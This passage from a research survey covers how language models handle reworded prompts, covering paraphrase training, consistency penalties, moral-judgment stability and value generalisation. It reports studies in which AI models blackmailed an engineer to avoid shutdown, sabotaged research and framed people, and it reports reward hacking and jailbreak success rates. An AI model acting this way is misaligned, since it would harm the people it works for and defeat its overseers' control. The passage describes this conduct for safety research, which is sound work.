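Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, tested augmentation on text models trained on a varied set of user requests. They had a language model paraphrase 10,000 of the requests once each and added the paraphrases to the training data. They tested the models on 100 new requests with ten paraphrases each. GPT-4o-mini judged how likely each reply was to be better than GPT-4's reply to the original request.

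Latent adversarial paraphrasing changes the model's hidden states instead of rewriting the text. It builds on the finding that the paraphrases with the worst replies tended to be further from the original request in the model's hidden states (a rank correlation of 0.36 between distance and loss of quality). Changing the hidden states directly gives control over that distance, which rewriting the text mostly does not.

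Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the model's weights stay fixed while an optimiser looks for the largest disturbance $\delta$ that barely changes the loss on the desired reply:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad |J_\delta - J_0| \le \epsilon$$

Here $J_0$ is the loss without the disturbance, $J_\delta$ is the loss with it, and $\epsilon$ is the allowed change. In the second step, the disturbance stays fixed while the model learns to produce the desired reply despite it. The older latent adversarial training reverses the first step. It limits the size of the disturbance and looks for one that does the most harm.

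The limit on the loss is an imperfect substitute for the requirement that a paraphrase keep its meaning, because a disturbance could change the meaning of a request without making the desired reply much less likely. The limit may also reduce how much the model can learn, since the model already handles any disturbance that hardly raises its loss.

The table compares five kinds of training. "Worst" uses only the worst of the ten replies to each request, and "average" uses all ten. The consistency loss trains the model to reply to a paraphrase as it does to the original request.

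| Training | Llama 3 8B, worst | Llama 3 8B, average | Mistral 7B, worst | Mistral 7B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.4% | 15.4% | 0.0% | 12.6% |
| Added paraphrases | 1.8% | 13.8% | 1.6% | 12.4% |
| Consistency loss | 3.1% | 11.6% | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.0% | 15.0% | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Latent adversarial paraphrasing | 2.0% | 15.5% | 1.6% | 14.1% |

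Adding paraphrases to the training data slightly improved worst-case scores but not average scores. Latent adversarial paraphrasing had the best average scores, but its worst-case scores were almost the same as those of plain augmentation.

The worst-case differences mean little because, with 100 requests, a single request can shift the score by a point. Another experiment in the same paper gives latent adversarial paraphrasing a worst-case score of 5.0% on Llama 3 instead of 2.0%, a larger difference than any between methods in the column. The results suggest that one paraphrase per request does little for a model with varied training data, but they can't show whether 20 would do more. Kang and colleagues found that a different kind of learned disturbance did help with learning new facts.

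### Penalties on inconsistency

Augmentation gives two wordings the same target, which only indirectly encourages a model to treat them alike. A developer can instead add a loss term that directly penalises differences between the model's results on the two wordings. One kind of term penalises differences in the model's answer probabilities, which is close to the definition of invariance to wording. Another penalises differences in risk, meaning the model's average loss or failure rate. Equal risk is a weaker requirement, because the model can do better on some questions and worse on others when the wording changes, yet have the same overall risk.

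In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) analyse another way that penalties on risk can go wrong. They consider prompts that express the same intent in different contexts. One, which they call the anchor, is a multiple-choice question that a program can mark reliably. Another is an open-ended request, perhaps with a story around it to trick the model, and a second model has to judge the response. Models usually do better on the anchor.

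Let $R_a$ be the risk on the anchor and $R_o$ the risk on the open-ended version. A symmetric penalty adds the squared gap, with a weight $\lambda$, to the average risk:

$$L_{\text{sym}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(R_a + R_o) + \lambda (R_a - R_o)^2$$

(A known method called V-REx penalises the variance of the risks, which for two contexts is a quarter of the squared gap.) The derivative with respect to the anchor's risk gives the effect of a small change in that risk on the loss:

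$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{sym}}}{\partial R_a} = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2\lambda (R_o - R_a)$$

Without the penalty, the derivative of the total loss with respect to the anchor's risk $R_a$ is always one half, so training pushes that risk down. With the penalty, the derivative turns negative once $\lambda$ exceeds $1/\big(4(R_o - R_a)\big)$, and making the model worse on the anchor then reduces the total loss.

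Suppose a model fails on 10% of anchors and 50% of open-ended prompts, and $\lambda$ is 1.25, twice the threshold for this gap.

| | Anchor risk | Open-ended risk | Average risk | Penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Anchor gets worse | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Open-ended version gets better | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

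The model would reduce the loss most by improving on the open-ended prompts, but that may be hard. It may be easier to get worse on the anchor, which also reduces the loss, even though the model then fails three times as many anchors and does no better on anything else.

### Anchor Invariance Regularization

Wang and colleagues prevent this with a method called Anchor Invariance Regularization. It uses a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as a fixed number when calculating how to change the weights. With the stop-gradient written as $\text{sg}$, the loss becomes

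$$L_{\text{AIR}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(R_a + R_o) + \lambda \big(R_o - \text{sg}[R_a]\big)^2$$

The penalty no longer contributes to the derivative with respect to $R_a$, which returns to one half. In the example, the derivative with respect to $R_o$ is $\tfrac{1}{2} + 2 \times 1.25 \times 0.4 = 1.5$. Training therefore pushes both risks down, with three times as much weight on the open-ended one. Under the symmetric penalty, the derivatives were −0.5 for the anchor risk and 1.5 for the open-ended risk.

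The method doesn't guarantee that the anchor's risk will stay low, because both kinds of prompt use the same weights and a change that helps with one can harm the other. The penalty also applies when the model does better on open-ended prompts than on anchors. If the model failed on 40% of anchors but only 5% of open-ended prompts, the derivative for the open-ended prompts would be about −0.4, and training would make the model worse on them. Wang and colleagues intend this as protection against reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores from a judge without doing the task well, but it would equally penalize a model that really was better at the open-ended prompts.

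They combined the method with reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-14B. For each intent, the model answered both the anchors and the open-ended versions several times, and they used the average rewards to estimate the two risks. The tests covered harmful requests, moral choices and school-level mathematics. The table shows worst-case accuracy across all versions of each intent, on new prompts produced by different models and procedures.

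| Domain | No penalty | Symmetric penalty | Anchor Invariance Regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 13.7% | 8.8% | 60.8% |
| Moral reasoning | 14.7% | 3.7% | 47.8% |
| Mathematics | 40.7% | 42.5% | 61.1% |

All three models trained on the same groups of prompts, so the large gains in safety and moral reasoning did not come from more varied data. A second reinforcement learning method gave similar gains in those two areas. The other mathematics results differed from the one in the table. With the second method, accuracy on new prompts fell slightly, from 54.9% to 51.3%, and accuracy on prompts like those in training changed little with either method. This fits the theory, because a program can mark most mathematics answers, so the anchors can add little reliability.

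Another experiment tested the method with a deliberately bad reward. On open-ended requests, the model earned full marks for using a phrase such as "I am sorry". Ordinary reinforcement learning quickly maximised this reward, but a separate judge found that the replies were not safe. With the anchors, the model still earned the reward, but the judge rated its replies much better.

The safety test uses harmful requests, so a model that refused too much, like those that Xue and colleagues fine-tuned on refusals, could do well on it. Wang and colleagues did reward constructive refusals, and the gains in moral reasoning show that their model had not simply stopped answering. But only a test on harmless requests with similar wording would show whether it refuses too much. Wang and colleagues also found that the hidden states for different versions of an intent were 17% closer together after training.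 Without the distances between different intents, this could mean that training had moved all the hidden states closer together.

It is also unclear whether the symmetric penalty failed for the reason the theory gives. The results combine anchors and open-ended prompts, so they don't show that the model got worse on the anchors. And the theory applies only to a strong penalty. The weight for Anchor Invariance Regularization was 0.0008. If the symmetric penalty had a similar weight, that weight was far below the threshold for any gap the reward scale allows, and something else must have caused the poor results.

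### When does a consistency term help?

Li and colleagues also added a consistency term to their robot training, but it did not clearly improve performance. The term penalised differences between the model's action probabilities after the original instruction and after a paraphrase. The success rate on held-out paraphrases was 81.2% with the term and 83.6% with augmentation alone. The margin of error on the difference ran from 8 points worse to 3 points better, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

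The penalty term most likely brought no improvement because augmentation had already removed the measurable drop in performance from rewording. Every demonstration came with a correct action, and augmentation trained the model to give that action after both wordings. A model that learns this well gives nearly the same probabilities for both, so the penalty is close to zero.

Anchor Invariance Regularization, by contrast, is used with open-ended prompts, which have a judge's score but no reliable target. Its penalty adds information from prompts that do have a reliable target. A consistency term should therefore help most when the developer trusts the model's behaviour on one version of a prompt but lacks good targets for the others. The consistency loss in Fu and Barez's comparison did not have this advantage, because their training data already included a good reply to each request.

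Google DeepMind's consistency training, published in 2025, also fits this pattern. It uses prompts with added text, such as a hint about the answer the user wants or a story designed to get around a refusal. One version trains the model to give the same response it gave to the clean prompt, which lacks the added text, and another trains its hidden states to match. Both reduced flattering agreement by about the same amount, but the first was better at preventing harmful answers. As with the anchors, the clean prompt supplies a fixed target, so the training does not directly reward worse behaviour on the clean prompt. But if the model's response to the clean prompt is wrong, the training will teach it to repeat the error when the text is added.

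### Reward models

Reward models, which score responses during reinforcement learning, can also be sensitive to wording. A model in training can then learn whatever phrasing raises its score, even if the content is no better.

*reWordBench*, a 2025 benchmark, tests reward models by changing their inputs in ways that should not affect which of two responses is better. Even small changes considerably lowered the accuracy of leading reward models, sometimes to below chance. In the same paper, a reward model trained to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase lost about half as much accuracy on one difficult set of conversations. This training also helped with changes other than paraphrasing, whereas the augmentation in *CoTinyVLA* helped only with wording.

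A reward model that gave every response the same score would avoid such a penalty entirely, so the model also has to keep learning which responses people prefer. To test whether they were still useful, the more consistent scores were used to choose other models' responses and to train those models. The resulting responses won up to 59% of comparisons with those obtained using an ordinary reward model.

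## Moral judgments under rewording

Many moral questions, unlike factual ones, have no agreed right answer to check a model's verdict against. In one of the clinical dilemmas that Chandak and colleagues wrote, a very premature baby has severe bleeding in the brain. The parents want treatment to continue, while several clinicians worry that the procedures are disproportionate. Hospital policy and state law allow either continuing intensive care or removing the breathing tube and keeping the baby comfortable. Twenty-five American physicians answered all 50 dilemmas, and in 24 of the dilemmas neither option won more than 70% of the votes.

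Researchers can still measure whether a verdict stays the same when a case is reworded and whether it changes when morally important facts change. This is weaker than the two-sided test for facts because, without an agreed new answer, testers can often check only whether the verdict changed, not whether the new verdict is correct.

### Paraphrases of clinical dilemmas

Chandak and colleagues tested both properties in Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They split each case into neutral background and phrases that expressed a value, such as the patient's preferred treatment. They generated ten paraphrases of each phrase at five levels of intensity, changing between about 20% and 100% of its words, and put each paraphrase back into the otherwise unchanged case. They also made reversed versions, in which a patient who had preferred one treatment now preferred the other.

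Each model answered every version ten times. The flip rate was the share of answers that differed from the model's majority answer to the original case. It was 3% when the original was repeated, below 9% at every level of paraphrase, and 23% when the values were reversed. Heavier paraphrasing raised the rate slightly, but paraphrase intensity explained less than 0.3% of the variation.

The study describes the paraphrase rates as statistically indistinguishable from the retest baseline (p = 0.58). This doesn't rule out an effect, because the test compares ranks and can miss a few cases in which rewording changes nearly every answer if most cases have no flips under either condition. On the other hand, the 3% baseline is probably a little too low, because the same ten runs also determined which answer counted as the majority. Rewording probably had some effect, but on average it added less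 than six percentage points. For comparison, when Chandak and colleagues later tested GPT-5.6 Sol, its majority recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in 6 of the 50 cases.

The low flip rates would be hard to interpret without the reversed versions, because the paraphrases changed only the value-laden phrases. A model that ignored those phrases and decided from the medical facts alone would have looked stable. GPT-4o-mini behaved much like this in the study that changed "to shame him" to "to shave him", where its ratings hardly moved. The rise to 23% with the reversed versions shows that the clinical models used at least some of the phrases.

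This does not show that the models gave patients' preferences the right weight. When a preference was reversed, 77% of answers stayed the same. Some of them should have, because a patient's preference is only one consideration and the others may still favour the same option. But the physicians answered only the original cases, so there is no human figure to compare with the 23% of answers that changed. The edits also left the background and both options untouched, so the result may not hold for fully rewritten cases.

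### Two other paraphrase tests

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested models from five families, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on ten scenarios, each worded two ways. Every model, with and without reasoning, gave the same yes-or-no verdict to both wordings in at least nine of the ten pairs. Madur therefore rejects the hypothesis that rewording often changes moral verdicts.

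Ten pairs are too few for that conclusion. A model that changed its verdict on a quarter of all such pairs would still be consistent on at least nine of the ten about 24% of the time. Many of the study's 100 scenarios are also classics of moral philosophy, such as the runaway trolley, so a model may recognise them and repeat the usual answers. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) raises a similar doubt about three models that never broke the rules in 27,000 altered trials of a published insider-trading scenario.

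*When Protection Overrides Consequences* uses many more prompts. In one, steady rain falls on a healthy spaniel in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour, and the model has to say which it would bring under cover first. The table shows how often four models put the living being first on the 262 prompts whose paraphrases passed the study's checks.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Change in points (95% interval) |
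|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.6% | −1.1 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

All four intervals include zero, but Jev's is wide enough to allow a shift of 22 points. The uncertainty is large because the 262 prompts are variations on only 34 scenes. The figures are also net changes, and the study does not report how many individual choices changed.

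The models did respond to a change in the facts. In ten scenes, the researchers put the living being in real danger and protected the object. In one, a cat falls from a high balcony while a cup drops towards a padded box. Across these scenes, the four models put the living being first 95% to 100% of the time.

The researchers also edited the models' written reasoning, which often contained claims such as "living beings come before property". Replacing such a claim with a neutral sentence made three Qwen models choose the living being 10 to 15 points less often. Paraphrasing the claim did not have this effect, so the models' choices depended on the claim's meaning and not just its wording.

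### Edited stories

The main evidence that moral verdicts are unstable comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva's *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026). They collected 2,939 stories from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models chose among five verdicts: the narrator was at fault, the other party was, everyone was, no one was, or there was too little information. Gemini 2.5 Flash then edited the stories, and the models judged them again.

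The table gives the share of verdicts that changed. The last column shows how often three runs on the unedited story failed to agree.

| Model | Surface edit | New point of view | Persuasive remark | Three identical runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
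| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of surface edits is largely within the range of chance. But three runs are more likely to disagree with each other by chance than one run is to differ from their majority. Without any edits, a single repeated run would differ from the majority roughly a third to two thirds as often as the three runs disagree, or about 3% to 6% of the time. The surface edits therefore probably had a small real effect, perhaps similar to that of the clinical paraphrases.

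Each surface edit removed a sentence, changed a minor detail or added an irrelevant sentence, and left the rest of the story unchanged, so the edits were not paraphrases. Some are clearly harmless, such as a remark that the weather was unusually warm, but others are less so. One edit removed the narrator's height and weight from a story about body image, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict. The 7.5% could therefore be too low for a full rewording, which changes many more words, and it could also include some reasonable responses to missing information.

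All four models were also older than those in the clinical study. The clinical study did not change the point of view, so its lower flip rates don't show that newer models no longer have this weakness.

### Is a new narrator new content?

When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold the story in the third person, with the narrator as "the main person", 27.3% of verdicts changed. When they kept the first person but removed the forum's language, so that "AITA" became "Am I at fault", 21.3% changed.

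There is a good argument that changing the narrator changes the content. A person who says "I asked her politely" has a reason to flatter themselves. In the third person, the same claim reads like an established fact, so a careful reader could trust it more and reach a different verdict. The opposing argument is that fault depends on what happened and not on who describes it. If the instructions say to take the story as true, the narrator should make no difference.

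The results fit neither argument well. If the models had been discounting biased narrators, fewer third-person verdicts should have blamed the main person alone, and more should have blamed the other party. Instead, changing the point of view made both verdicts less common, and the models more often blamed everyone or no one. The first-person edit kept the same narrator but had most of the effect of the third-person edit. Much of the instability must therefore have another cause. The forum's vocabulary may suggest a particular style of judging. The instructions may also have differed, since the paper describes them as tailored to each format in one place and as identical in another.

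The models treated a narrator's attitude as evidence. In one story, a man questions his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models first said that no one was at fault, but they blamed him when his closing question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". The events were the same, but the new sentence adds information about him, so a change of verdict is not obviously a mistake. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that even their changes of point of view can alter how responsible someone seems, or how close to the other party.

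A developer who wants to train a model on reworded moral stories must first decide whether the narrator is part of the content. If so, a third-person retelling needs its own target verdict.

### How the question is put

Verdicts also changed when the story stayed the same and only the instructions differed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared three structured prompts: one asked for the verdict and then an explanation, one reversed that order, and one placed the instructions in the system prompt (a separate message that sets up the model's task). On average, two of these prompts produced the same verdict 67.6% of the time. Four models that reason before answering also changed 19.4% of their verdicts overall.

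The paper concludes that these choices matter more than any edit to the story, but the comparison is uneven. The sample for this test had equal numbers of four kinds of verdict. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed only the other party, and the models changed that verdict least often. The smaller sample therefore had a higher proportion of unstable cases.

Removing the instructions had a larger effect. Given only the story, the models blamed the narrator alone in 9% of replies, compared with 38% when they had to give a verdict first. They mostly offered support and practical advice, and about a fifth of their replies to unedited stories contained no verdict. Another model sorted these replies into the five categories, and two people who did the same agreed only 66% of the time. They agreed 89% of the time on the simpler question of whether the reply blamed the narrator,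 so the drop in blame is better supported than the exact number of changed verdicts.

Adding "not" to a question causes a different kind of error. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested 23 models on 14 high-stakes scenarios, using questions that were logically equivalent after adjusting the answers for the "not". Some models endorsed an action 80% to 97% of the time even when asked whether the person should *not* take it. This is over-invariance if the models overlooked the word. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), agreement between models fell from 73% to 59% when the question contained a "not". People who read a sample of the replies confirmed that the instability was real, but found that forcing each reply into "agree" or "disagree" had exaggerated it.

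### Stable verdicts can still be poor ones

A model can answer consistently even when a case warrants doubt. In the clinical study, the models' answers varied no more on dilemmas that divided physicians than on the others (average correlation −0.005). If physicians split almost evenly and a model always recommends the same option, every patient who consults it gets that recommendation, even though the other is also defensible. The models' explanations were more balanced and usually mentioned values on both sides before settling on one.

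Some researchers want tests to examine a model's reasons as well as its verdicts. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that existing evaluations may not measure moral reasoning adequately. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, a *Nature* paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities makes a similar case and proposes tests that would show how and why a model responds as it does. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models' written explanations tended to change along with the verdict, so the explanations are imperfect evidence of this.

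Training can also make verdicts more consistent without making them better. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma 4 model on 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables*. The model wrote eight competing arguments at a time and compared them in pairs. Reinforcement learning then favoured the arguments the model had judged best. The researchers then tested the model on other collections of moral questions.

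| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the way the user has framed the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the accepted moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became much less sensitive to the order of the options, but it was about as likely as before to side with whoever told the story. It also accepted users' framing more often and did slightly worse on the fables. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to base them on the premises in the prompt, because its training doesn't reward it for questioning those premises.

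The experiment used one small model and one run of each kind of training, although two variants of the method showed the same split between consistency and judgment. The training also swapped options rather than rewording text, so the result does not show what training on paraphrases would do. Wang and colleagues' invariance penalty raised worst-case accuracy on moral questions, but those questions had answers that a program could check.

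Four worked examples in the prompt, chosen for this purpose, helped more than the training did. They cut the effect of option order to 2.1% and siding with the narrator to 26.8%. The drawback was that the model then accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of replies.

A test that only counts changed answers can easily miss a model that sides with the narrator. If the model tells both parties in a quarrel "you did nothing wrong", it gives the same answer but reverses its judgment of who was at fault. Careless paraphrase augmentation could teach this error. If a rewriting model retells a quarrel from the other person's side, the developer has to change the target answer to preserve the original judgment. Keeping "you did nothing wrong" as the target rewards agreement with whoever is speaking.

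## Training values so that they hold in new situations

Training a model on reworded harmful requests can make its refusals depend less on wording. But a model also needs to apply its values where refusing doesn't help, as with the shop website that has reviews by its own staff. Researchers have studied such situations by changing the reasons given in the training data, the documents a model reads beforehand, or the behaviour that earns a reward.

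### Refusing reworded requests

Harmful requests are hard to reword at scale because language models often refuse to paraphrase them. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) avoids this by first replacing the words that make a request harmful with labelled gaps, such as "illicit substance". A model can then translate and paraphrase the resulting template without refusing. The gaps can be filled with harmful terms to make new harmful requests, or with harmless terms to make requests that look much the same but should be answered. For each original request and language, the researchers made one main template and two paraphrases of it, and filled each with about five sets of terms.

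In a test of seven open-weight models on 500 requests kept out of training, in 44 languages, all seven gave harmful answers more often to the paraphrases than to the main wording. The rate rose from 9.3% to 11.2% for Olmo 3.1 32B and from 11.7% to 15.4% for Apertus 70B, but only from 0.2% to 0.3% for Qwen3.5 27B.

In a second collection, of 200 short, direct requests in 60 languages, six of the seven models gave harmful answers slightly less often to the paraphrases than to the originals. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that a paraphrase of a short request mostly restates it. Many of the 500 requests in the first collection are long prompts designed to get round refusals, and rewording one of those also changes its framing. If so, the extra failures in the first collection come partly from the change in framing.

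The terms used to fill the gaps in the templates also mattered. In the first collection, Apertus 70B gave a harmful answer to 14.4% of the templates with the first set of terms, and to 25.8% with at least one set. More attempts would raise the figure even if the terms made no difference, but only 5.8% of the templates drew a harmful answer with every set. The model therefore often refused one version of a sentence and complied with another that differed in little more than the items named. A developer who only reworded each request would miss these failures.

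For training, the researchers used 2,000 other requests from the first collection, expanded in the same way. Refusals made up about a tenth of the training signal, helpful answers to harmless requests about a sixth, and general instruction data the rest. A second stage trained each model to prefer its own better answers to its worse ones. The table compares three models before and after both stages, using the second collection for the first three rows.

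| | Apertus 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, 43 training languages | 10.2% → 1.1% | 24.3% → 2.8% | 16.0% → 2.0% |
| Harmful answers, 16 new languages | 11.0% → 2.3% | 15.1% → 3.3% | 16.0% → 2.1% |
| Harmless look-alikes refused | 10.3% → 6.3% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 4.5% → 5.3% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 63.3% → 51.4% | 83.0% → 76.2% | 84.0% → 68.5% |

On average, the refusals carried over to requests from a different collection and to languages not in the training data. There were some exceptions, including one in a training language, Amharic, where Olmo's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. For requests wrapped in text meant to get around refusals, all three models' rates of harmful answers fell from between 22% and 32% to 1% or less. But the training data included wrapped requests, so this isn't clear evidence of resistance to a new kind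 of attack.

Olmo's increase in wrongly refused requests may be too high, because human reviewers agreed that a supposedly harmless request was harmless only 65% of the time. The loss in mathematics is harder to dismiss, and the researchers think their general instruction data may have caused part of it. None of their training runs used the 2,000 original requests without templates, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from rewording, translation or new terms.

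### Good conduct with and without reasons

In 2025, Anthropic reported that AI models from several developers sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional scenarios. In one, a model working as a company's email agent learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and threatened to reveal the engineer's affair. Researchers call such behaviour agentic misalignment. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of Claude, its family of models.

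Almost all the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues believe that in situations this training didn't cover, the model fell back on expectations from pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. One of their tests fits this explanation. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less often when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name. The choice was the same under every name, so the model's good conduct depended partly on a detail that should not have mattered.

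Training Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios like the test reduced its average misconduct across three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) only from 22% to 15%. The researchers generated thousands of situations in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing system. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not take the unethical option, and trained the model on them.

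They then changed the replies by adding an instruction to the prompt used to generate them, for example to think carefully about the role of AI and to oppose deception. They removed the instruction before training. The AI's decisions stayed the same, but its replies discussed the ethics of the choice. One such reply explains that altering performance data would be falsification and that the AI should object openly through the proper channels. A reply made without the instruction is mostly about a boat-repair task and rules out sabotage in one sentence. Training on the replies with reasons reduced misconduct to about 3%.

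| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good decisions | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good decisions with ethical reasons | 29 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The second and third rows use similar scenarios and amounts of text, and the results changed little when every set had exactly 8,000 transcripts. The difference between the rows must therefore come from the replies. The reasons given in the replies may not account for all of it, since the added instructions could also have made the replies firmer or more cautious. These reasons appear only in the visible replies, because the model's separate hidden reasoning was switched off.

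### Learning from other people's dilemmas

The last row of the table is the most surprising. It covers conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The AI has no tools, no goal of its own to protect and no shutdown to avoid. In one conversation, the person responsible for a power grid's cyber-security asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. The AI declines to name a figure, says the people accountable for the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up their decisions.

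Three million tokens of this advice reduced misconduct about as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The advice-trained model also did better on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of bad behaviour. The model had generalised from one situation to another, which goes beyond rewording on the ladder of variation described at the start.

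The advice set went through several rounds of editing, which were tested by leaving out one at a time. In one round, Claude rewrote the users' messages to make them better and more natural. Without this round, misconduct was 2%, within the margin of error. In another, Claude rewrote the replies to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. Without that round, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Almost all of the effect therefore came from improving the target replies rather than the prompts, which are the only part that paraphrase augmentation changes.

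This also complicates the comparison with the test-like scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues describe the final rewriting only for the advice set, so that set may have worked with so little text because its replies were better, not because its situations were different. Rewriting the replies in both sets the same way would make the comparison fairer.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that resembled the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. This pattern resembles the shallow generalization found with contaminated benchmarks, although the two models differ in many other ways. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on test-like scenarios risky because it lowers the measured rate of misconduct without reducing misconduct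 much in general, which makes the remaining problems harder to find.

### Tools that the model never needs

Some variation in the prompts did help in another experiment. The researchers used reinforcement learning on chats in which a user makes a harmful request, usually with a short system prompt or none. They left the user's message unchanged but added descriptions of tools and wrote longer, more varied system prompts, some of which described circumstances in which the harmful request might seem acceptable. The tools were never useful for the request, and a human was always present, so the chats were still very different from the tests of autonomous behaviour.

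Misconduct on those tests nevertheless fell faster when the training included these chats, an effect the researchers call small but significant. A plausible reason is that a model trained only on plain chats can learn to behave well only when no tools are present. Adding irrelevant tools to the training chats prevents this, much as paraphrases with different openings stop a model from relying on one opening phrase. The experiment changed the tools and system prompts together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

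### Reciting a constitution or acting on it

A developer can also write down the intended values and train the model on the text. In Anthropic's synthetic document training, Claude wrote blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other documents discussing its constitution, and Anthropic trained a base model on them before training it to chat. These documents are auxiliary views of the constitution, like those that helped models learn facts. Some criticized the constitution, because real internet text would include criticism.

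The researchers also turned the documents into chats in which a user asks about Claude's values and the model replies with the same information. Training on the chats taught the constitution less well than training on the documents. The researchers suggest that a base model is used to picking up knowledge from documents, while chats mainly teach it how to use knowledge it already has.

Stories added something further. The researchers generated about 12,000 stories that showed an AI behaving well under ordinary pressures, such as a difficult conversation, and that narrated its reasons. None was about blackmail. Adding them to the documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. (The starting rate is higher than in the earlier experiments because these models began from a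 base model and had only general chat training.)

A model could learn to recite a constitution without following it. To check for this, Kutasov and colleagues compared many models trained on different amounts of this text. Models that recalled more of the constitution also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less often. This rules out pure recitation, because learning only to recite would not have changed a model's conduct in a blackmail scenario that the constitution never mentions. The correlation doesn't show that recall produces good conduct, since more training text could improve both separately.

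The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, which suggests that they had not fully adopted the values. This difference remained after further training on good replies and was still present in Claude Opus 4.5.

The benefits lasted through later training, at least in a smaller model. The researchers ran reinforcement learning on four versions of it, and the three that had already trained on the constitution documents kept their advantage throughout.

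The authors acknowledge most of the study's limits. They worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and don't know how the methods scale. They don't expect the methods to stop a model from exploiting faulty rewards during reinforcement learning. They can't fully explain why documents work better than chats, and they don't know whether the stories needed to show psychological health or just a kind AI. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 0% on the agentic misalignment tests, but these cover a handful of scenarios, and the authors warn against treating the score as a guarantee.

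### Identical examples, different values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on documents changes what it later learns from examples. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same chats, in which an assistant states preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. They had first trained each copy on documents about a different "model spec", a description of how the model should behave. One spec attributed the cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other to a liking for American things.

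The two copies then generalised differently. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models that had read the documents but not trained on the cheese chats showed these values less strongly, so training on the chats strengthened whichever value the documents had already attached to them. Baines and colleagues' trading-ship experiment has the same design.

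Rewording the cheese chats could not have settled which value the model should learn. Let $v_1$ be a preference for affordable things and $v_2$ a preference for American things, and suppose that both lead to the same response $y_i$ for every training prompt $x_i$. A correct paraphrase $x_i^{(m)}$ has the same content as the original, so both values lead to $y_i$ there as well. If $D$ is the whole augmented data set, Bayes' rule gives the relative support for the two values after training:

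$$\frac{P(v_1 \mid D)}{P(v_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(v_1)}{P(v_2)} \prod_{i,m} \frac{p(y_i \mid x_i^{(m)}, v_1)}{p(y_i \mid x_i^{(m)}, v_2)} = \frac{P(v_1)}{P(v_2)}$$

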